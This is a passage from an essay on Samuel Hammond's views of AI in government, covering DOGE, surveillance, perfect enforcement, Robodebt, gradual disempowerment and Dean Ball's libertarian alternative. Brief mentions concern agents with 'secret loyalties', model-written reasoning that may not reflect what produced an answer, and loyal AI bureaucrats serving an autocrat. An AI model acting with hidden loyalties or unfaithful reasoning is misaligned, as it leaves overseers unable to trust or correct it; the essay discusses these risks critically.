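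The political scientist Henry Farrell raises a deeper objection in *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, arguing that people who want to reform bureaucracy disagree about whom it should answer to. They can therefore buy the same software for opposite purposes. DOGE's supporters want officials, or the software that replaces them, to carry out the leader's orders faithfully, while other reformers want to free officials from red tape so that they can use their judgment and respond to the public.

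That post uses the term "DOGEMaxing" without naming Hammond. It accompanies a longer Knight First Amendment Institute paper, *AI as Social Technology*, which Farrell wrote with the statistician Cosma Shalizi in 2026. *AI as Social Technology* names Hammond, cites his essay, and argues that ideas like those in his 2025 paper gave DOGE an intellectual justification. Farrell and Shalizi call Hammond's paper itself "less ideologically loaded" and accept that the cuts had many other causes.

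Hammond does not fit neatly into either of Farrell's camps. He suggested in his testimony that AI could summarise each agency's work for its managers and let Congress monitor it almost in real time, an idea he nicknamed "Inspector General-GPT". Agencies would answer to elected legislators as well as the president, which is better than obedience to one leader. But both kinds of monitoring are top-down, and neither gives caseworkers more freedom to help the people they serve.

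Farrell and Shalizi also directly criticise the 2025 paper's prediction that AI agents will weigh trade-offs dispassionately, because many official decisions involve goals with no common measure. In the 1930s, for example, the Works Progress Administration had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help. A better model could predict the effects of each choice, but somebody would still have to decide how much each goal mattered.

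Farrell and Shalizi's other criticism is that software may apply the usual category to an unusual case with misplaced confidence, while a caseworker can rethink what the rule is for. They expect this weakness in any AI descended from current methods. That is less certain than their point about goals, because the best models now solve mathematical problems that no one had solved before. Still, an agency should check how a system handles rare cases before relying on it, since good average performance can hide failures on them.

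### How fast to move

Daron Acemoglu, whose work is the source of Hammond's idea of the narrow corridor, has made a formal case for slower adoption. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), he and the economist Todd Lensman model a technology that raises productivity in every sector that adopts it but may turn out to be dangerous. Society learns about the danger over time, and if a disaster occurs, some sectors cannot go back to their old methods. In the model, it is therefore best to adopt the technology slowly at first, to limit exposure, and speed up as confidence in its safety grows.

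In the model, if the possible damage grows in proportion to the productivity gains, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, because there is more to lose if it goes wrong. Private firms adopt it too quickly because they do not bear all the damage themselves.

Acemoglu and Lensman write about sectors of an economy, not government agencies. Judging from his testimony, Hammond would likely reply that an agency cannot wait safely while everyone else adopts AI. A factory that delays only misses some growth, whereas a court or tax office that delays faces a growing volume of machine-written filings. He told Congress that the risks of using AI in government had to be balanced against "the greater risks" of adopting it too slowly.

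That reply is convincing for uses of AI that an agency can easily abandon. If a model searches emails badly, the lawyers can go back to reading them. The reply is much weaker when adoption destroys the alternative, as when an agency dismisses the only people who know how to do the work. Acemoglu and Lensman's reasoning applies to government most strongly in such cases, and DOGE often began with them.

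Hammond now thinks there is less time. On 2 November 2026, he renamed the foundation's AI policy programme "Super Intelligence Policy" in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* and called the prospect of AI automating its own research an urgent question of "national readiness". He wrote that the leading models were already superintelligent "by any commonsense definition". In his 2023 scenario, superintelligence arrived in about 2045. He now uses the word more loosely, for persistent agents that beat human experts in several respects, so the two dates are not directly comparable. But he has largely dropped the long period in which he once expected institutions to decay or reform.

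The same statement warns that untested agents on government systems could have "secret loyalties" to someone other than the agency using them. This is in tension with Hammond's 2024 complaint about extra layers of oversight. The two are compatible if ordinary software gets quick approval and powerful agents get serious tests, and his 2023 testimony had already supported safety tests for the largest models. But an agency that wants to move fast would then need engineers who can test agents for hidden loyalties, and it would have to hire them under the civil service rules that Hammond wants to change.

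## How AI could make the state too powerful, and what would restrain it

If Hammond's reforms were adopted and agencies ran on AI that worked, the government would be better at almost everything it does, including watching and punishing people. In his first *AI and Leviathan* essay, on the Foundation for American Innovation's website, Hammond wrote that AI puts liberal democracy "on a knife edge" between state collapse and Chinese-style surveillance. He and his co-authors describe several ways a free country could gradually become despotic.

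### Fear of a dangerous few

Fear is one thing that could make the state too powerful. Hammond recalls that before 2001, airport security was almost invisible and people could drive between Canada and the United States without a passport. Then 19 terrorists killed nearly 3,000 people in one morning, letters containing anthrax killed five more, and a passenger tried to light a bomb in his shoe during a flight. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers, and airports tightened their checks on everyone.

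Hammond thinks the United States over-reacted to the September 11 attacks. He cites an estimate that fear of flying led to about 1,600 extra road deaths in the following year. The fear of terrorism later faded, but the security controls stayed, and officials used some of them against domestic threats. He expects a few dangerous AI users to bring about screening, which could last just as long.

He also imagines AI making airport security invisible again. Cameras in the terminal would capture each traveller's face, and AI would compare it with a database of suspects, then check the person's expression, body language and social media posts for warning signs. Travellers would be glad to keep their shoes on, but without a queue they might not realise that the government is checking them, and people rarely object to a search they don't notice.

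The years since 2001 are a little more encouraging than Hammond suggests. Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015, and airports stopped making most passengers remove their shoes in 2025. Free societies can take back emergency powers, but both changes took well over a decade, and Congress acted only after Edward Snowden leaked the phone programme's existence.

### Cheap monitoring

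Governments can regulate only what they can measure, which is why they register births and make companies file accounts. Bullock and colleagues expect AI to make monitoring cheap, which would let governments see far more of what happens in society. Police now tend to look through camera footage after somebody reports a crime. With AI, they could monitor every camera continuously and find offences that nobody reported. The government could then enforce its existing rules more strictly and start watching activities it now leaves alone.

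People would have AI too, and could use it to set up complicated financial structures or fake identities. Billions of AI agents might also produce too much activity for any agency to follow. Bullock and colleagues call this a "legibility arms race". Digital money has already helped both sides. Electronic payments made black markets harder to run in countries such as India, while cryptocurrencies gave money launderers new options, even though Bitcoin records every transaction in public.

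The people who hide best in such a race may not be the ones who most need privacy. A rich tax evader can use shell companies, while a nurse's wages, rent and phone location are already in a database. The state could end up knowing far more about ordinary people than about serious criminals, which would damage liberty without doing much for order.

### Perfect enforcement

Cheap monitoring makes perfect enforcement possible, meaning that officials could detect and punish every breach of a rule, including those they used to miss or overlook. Many penalties make sense only because officials catch few offenders. In a hypothetical example, if the fine for rolling through a stop sign is $200 and the police catch 1 per cent of offences, each offence costs the driver $2 on average. If cameras catch every offence, each one costs $200, even though the law hasn't changed. A driver who did this once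 on each of 250 working days would owe $50,000 a year, up from about $500.

Legislators could cut the fine to $2 to restore the average cost, but an officer would still have no discretion to let off a driver hurrying to hospital. Bullock and colleagues argue that many laws rely on this kind of leniency, and that perfect enforcement could freeze old rules in place. They also think automated enforcement could help by exposing badly written laws and creating pressure to reform them. Such pressure is plausible for traffic rules, which most voters break, but much less likely for a law that mainly affects an unpopular minority.

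Their real example is Tesla's 2022 recall of nearly 54,000 cars whose driving software rolled through stop signs. They write that regulators held the software to a standard that would seem draconian for people. They also write that it had picked up the habit from data on human drivers, but Tesla had deliberately programmed the rolling stop as a feature, which worked only at very low speed and when the car detected nobody moving nearby. Tesla disabled the feature in a software update.

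Changing the product made every car comply, so the regulator did not have to catch any at a junction. The state could therefore enforce a law perfectly through the design of machines, without any new surveillance of their owners.

Hammond discussed the subject again in his February 2026 interview with Forethought. Forethought's programme notes describe perfect enforcement of existing laws as "effectively totalitarian", which is too broad. Few people would feel oppressed if the police solved every murder. The danger is in perfectly enforcing the many minor rules that people can live with only because officials enforce them loosely.

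### Centralised control

Officials restrain rulers partly because there are so many of them. An order to harass the government's opponents has to go through many people, and some may refuse, delay or call a journalist. In a system-level bureaucracy, a few people could change the software's instructions and the whole agency would follow. Bullock and colleagues expect control to become this concentrated even if the AI does exactly what its controllers want, unless governments deliberately spread control more widely.

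Australia's Robodebt scheme did great harm with far simpler software. The government used it to look for welfare overpayments by averaging each recipient's annual income over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would seem to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when they truthfully reported no income. Claimants then had to prove the calculation wrong. The government dropped the method in 2019 during a court case, and in 2020 it agreed to refund A$721 million on about 470,000 debts.

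Scholars of public administration use the term "administrative evil" for serious harm that officials do in the course of ordinary work. Bullock and colleagues take five paths to it from a 2021 paper that Bullock wrote with Matthew Young and two others:

- Quantification bias: the agency gives too much weight to what it can count.
- Organisational value misalignment: the AI pursues goals that differ from the agency's own.
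- Technical inscrutability: nobody can tell how the system reached a decision.
- AI exuberance: officials adopt AI out of enthusiasm, whether or not it suits the task.
- Control centralisation: decisions move into the hands of a few people.

They expect value misalignment, inscrutability and centralisation to persist with AGI, and think centralisation may be the most important. They do not explain why the other two problems, neglect of things that are hard to count and exuberance among officials, would fade. A more capable system might well correct the first, but better AI would give officials more reason to be enthusiastic.

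Hammond has been willing to accept some centralisation. He told the Center for Humane Technology in 2025 that staying in the corridor would take something like DOGE, detached from the usual political constraints, and he described its task as using technology to "reestablish executive control over the bureaucracy". Elected leaders need officials to carry out their policies, but some of the constraints that slow reform also stop a leader from abusing control over them.

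### The proposed safeguards

Privacy-enhancing technology lets an agency learn one fact from a set of data without seeing the rest. Some kinds of encryption let a computer calculate with scrambled data and return a scrambled answer that only the holder of the key can read. A tax office could check whether someone had under-reported their interest income without reading their bank statements. Bullock and colleagues also cite methods for proving that nobody has altered the data and for controlling its later use. The main weakness is political, because a government that wants the full statements can demand them.

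Complete privacy would also protect criminals, so Bullock and colleagues suggest "authorized privacy piercing" in well-defined circumstances. They do not say who would authorize it, what evidence would be required or who would hold the keys. In 1993 the US government proposed such a system for telephones, the Clipper chip, in which two federal agencies would each hold part of every key. The researcher Matt Blaze soon found a way to use the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access, and the plan failed.

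Identity checks that reveal only what is needed are more practical. A passport office could give people a digitally signed credential that proves to a website that they are over 18 without revealing their name or date of birth. But Bullock and colleagues also suggest continuous identity checks based on people's bodies and behaviour, which would require constant observation and which they acknowledge could be oppressive.

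Human oversight means that officials approve or reject what the AI recommends, and answer to elected politicians for the results. How well this works depends largely on the officials' workload. An official reviewing 1,000 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than 29 seconds for each, and will probably approve nearly all of them. Bullock and colleagues call for "clear frameworks" of democratic oversight, but they don't set a limit on caseloads or propose a right to have a person decide a case from scratch.

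Reviewers would do better if they could see the reasons for a recommendation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to trace which parts of a neural network produce a given output, but they cannot yet do this fully for large models. Reviewers can also read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, though that text may not reflect what produced the answer. Explanations also have to reach the people affected. Robodebt's arithmetic was simple, but it still took years and a court case to stop the scheme.

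As an example of public scrutiny, Bullock and colleagues cite Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X. Users add notes to misleading posts, and a note counts for more if people from different political sides find it helpful. X publishes the code, so outsiders can inspect it. Hammond also praised the system in his 2025 interview and wondered what similar solutions might exist for government. Neither he nor the paper describes one in detail, and some agencies would struggle to be as open. For example, a tax office that published its exact method for choosing audits would help people avoid being audited.

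### Whether society would keep up

Most of these safeguards rely on the government agreeing to restrain itself, but staying in the corridor requires a society strong enough to force it to. Adopting AI could give an Absent Leviathan the capacity it lacks, but the same tools could produce a despotic one unless society's power grows too. Governments cannot safely postpone strengthening society, because in Acemoglu and Robinson's model a society that falls too far behind the state tends to fall further behind.

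Hammond thinks AI will strengthen both the state and society. In 2025 he said it would give individuals "the power of a CIA or a Mossad agent". But the power Acemoglu and Robinson have in mind is people's ability to organise. Someone with a spy's tools can hide from the state or harm other people, but cannot remove a government alone. Fear of such people might even lead voters to accept more surveillance. AI would do more to keep the state and society in balance if it helped a union or a local newspaper work through thousands of pages of official records.

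Hammond's own account of recent history suggests that despotic states may adapt well to AI. He said social media brought down weak states in the Arab Spring, while China noticed and took control of its information networks, which has left it well prepared for powerful AI. He added that "some kind of surveillance state probably is going to be inevitable". He did not call this good or bad, and said the question was how to limit and govern it. He mainly recommended that Western countries keep their lead in AI and export the technology, including surveillance tools with built-in privacy protections. That might help people in the countries that buy the tools, but it does little to help Western citizens restrain their own governments.

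### When the state no longer needs its citizens

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence even if no tyrant set out to take it. States listen to citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices. Workers can strike, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI provides the state's income, army and administration, citizens may still have the vote but will have nothing to withhold. Competition between states would make this worse, because a government that spent less on people it no longer needed could spend more on AI.

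On Robert Wiblin's podcast, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, drew a comparison with the English aristocracy. The aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but they mostly missed out on the wealth it created. Voters could likewise keep their formal rights while real power moved elsewhere. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* describes a universal basic income as part of the standard answer to mass unemployment, but warns that the powerful would have less incentive to care about people. People living on that income would depend on the state far more than it depended on them.

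Bullock and colleagues do not discuss this objection, but their account of industrialisation supports it. If factory jobs helped democracy by making mass movements harder to suppress, losing those jobs should make democracy less secure. Their proposal for digital twins does not solve the problem, because the government can learn from a twin what a citizen wants but gains no new reason to comply.

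*Liberalism Forever* (2026) offers a more hopeful precedent. Marx expected industrial capitalism to end in crisis, but he did not foresee how liberal institutions would respond. Democracies built welfare states, and wages rose far above those of his time. Nobody could have predicted the details, so the right institutions for AI may still appear even if we can't imagine them now. But nineteenth-century workers had the bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove.

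Pensioners are better evidence against the objection. Most do no paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. This suggests that people can keep their influence without jobs as long as elections decide who governs. But elections are secure only if officials and soldiers refuse to help a leader ignore the result. The notes to Forethought's episode on *Liberalism Forever* raise the possibility that loyal AI bureaucrats and armies could let an autocrat rule without human supporters. Democracy might survive mass unemployment alone, but it would be in much greater danger if AI also replaced officials and soldiers.

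### Dubai and Denmark

Hammond's 2026 interview covered whether future states will look more like Dubai than Denmark, which depends partly on the same problem. Forethought's newsletter calls the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which includes Dubai, a preview of "post-scarcity governance". The phrase is Forethought's, but it fits Hammond's view that political systems depend on technology. Denmark funds its welfare state largely by taxing work and purchases. The UAE has no personal income tax, and oil has made its ruling families rich. It gives generous benefits to its citizens, who are about a tenth of its residents, and bans political parties. If AI made wages a small part of national income, more governments might be able to fund themselves without relying on their citizens' work.

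The listener who quoted Hammond on guest workers also quoted him calling the UAE "very westernized" and a force for a more secular and liberal Islam. The listener objected that the UAE was probably supporting the Rapid Support Forces, a militia accused of mass killings in Sudan.

The comparison with Dubai is also a problem for Hammond's theory. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, a rich, efficient state whose citizens cannot remove their rulers is still a Despotic Leviathan. If later states do resemble Dubai, they will have left the corridor even though they adopted AI successfully.

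### A more libertarian answer

Dean W. Ball, who was the main staff author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, is more suspicious of the state than Hammond is. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, an essay for his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he calls the state "a kind of tragic necessity". Hammond's think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, posted the essay's opening on its website in May 2026. Ball thinks AI may one day perform enough of the state's core functions to allow new forms of civilisation, a prospect that both intrigues him as a libertarian and frightens him as a conservative.

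Ball opposes almost all regulation of AI but makes an exception for catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks on hospitals and power plants. A company worth $800 billion could never pay for $5 trillion of damage, so it has too little reason to prevent such damage. He also thinks the state will step in regardless of what libertarians want, and he greatly fears that national security agencies will then try to keep the best AI for themselves. He therefore wants private institutions to stand between the government and the AI companies, so that officials get some control but not a monopoly.

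Hammond wants the state to become good at using AI, while Ball's priority is to limit the state's control over AI before it tries to take too much. Hammond shares some of this concern, and has said that a secret government project to build AI would be very dangerous. Ball's proposal has the advantage of including a restraint outside government, which most of the safeguards in the 2025 paper lack. But his private institutions would also need to stay independent of the companies, which might be hard if they relied on those companies for money or information.

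Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* argues that free-market liberals are now in an awkward position because some leaders of the industry they defend believe they are building a tool for world government. Ball replied that he does not expect a single AI to take control. He compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, which he thinks turned out well even though much of it "was done to people rather than by them". Even if no single AI takes control, several AI companies could become too powerful for either the state or society to restrain.
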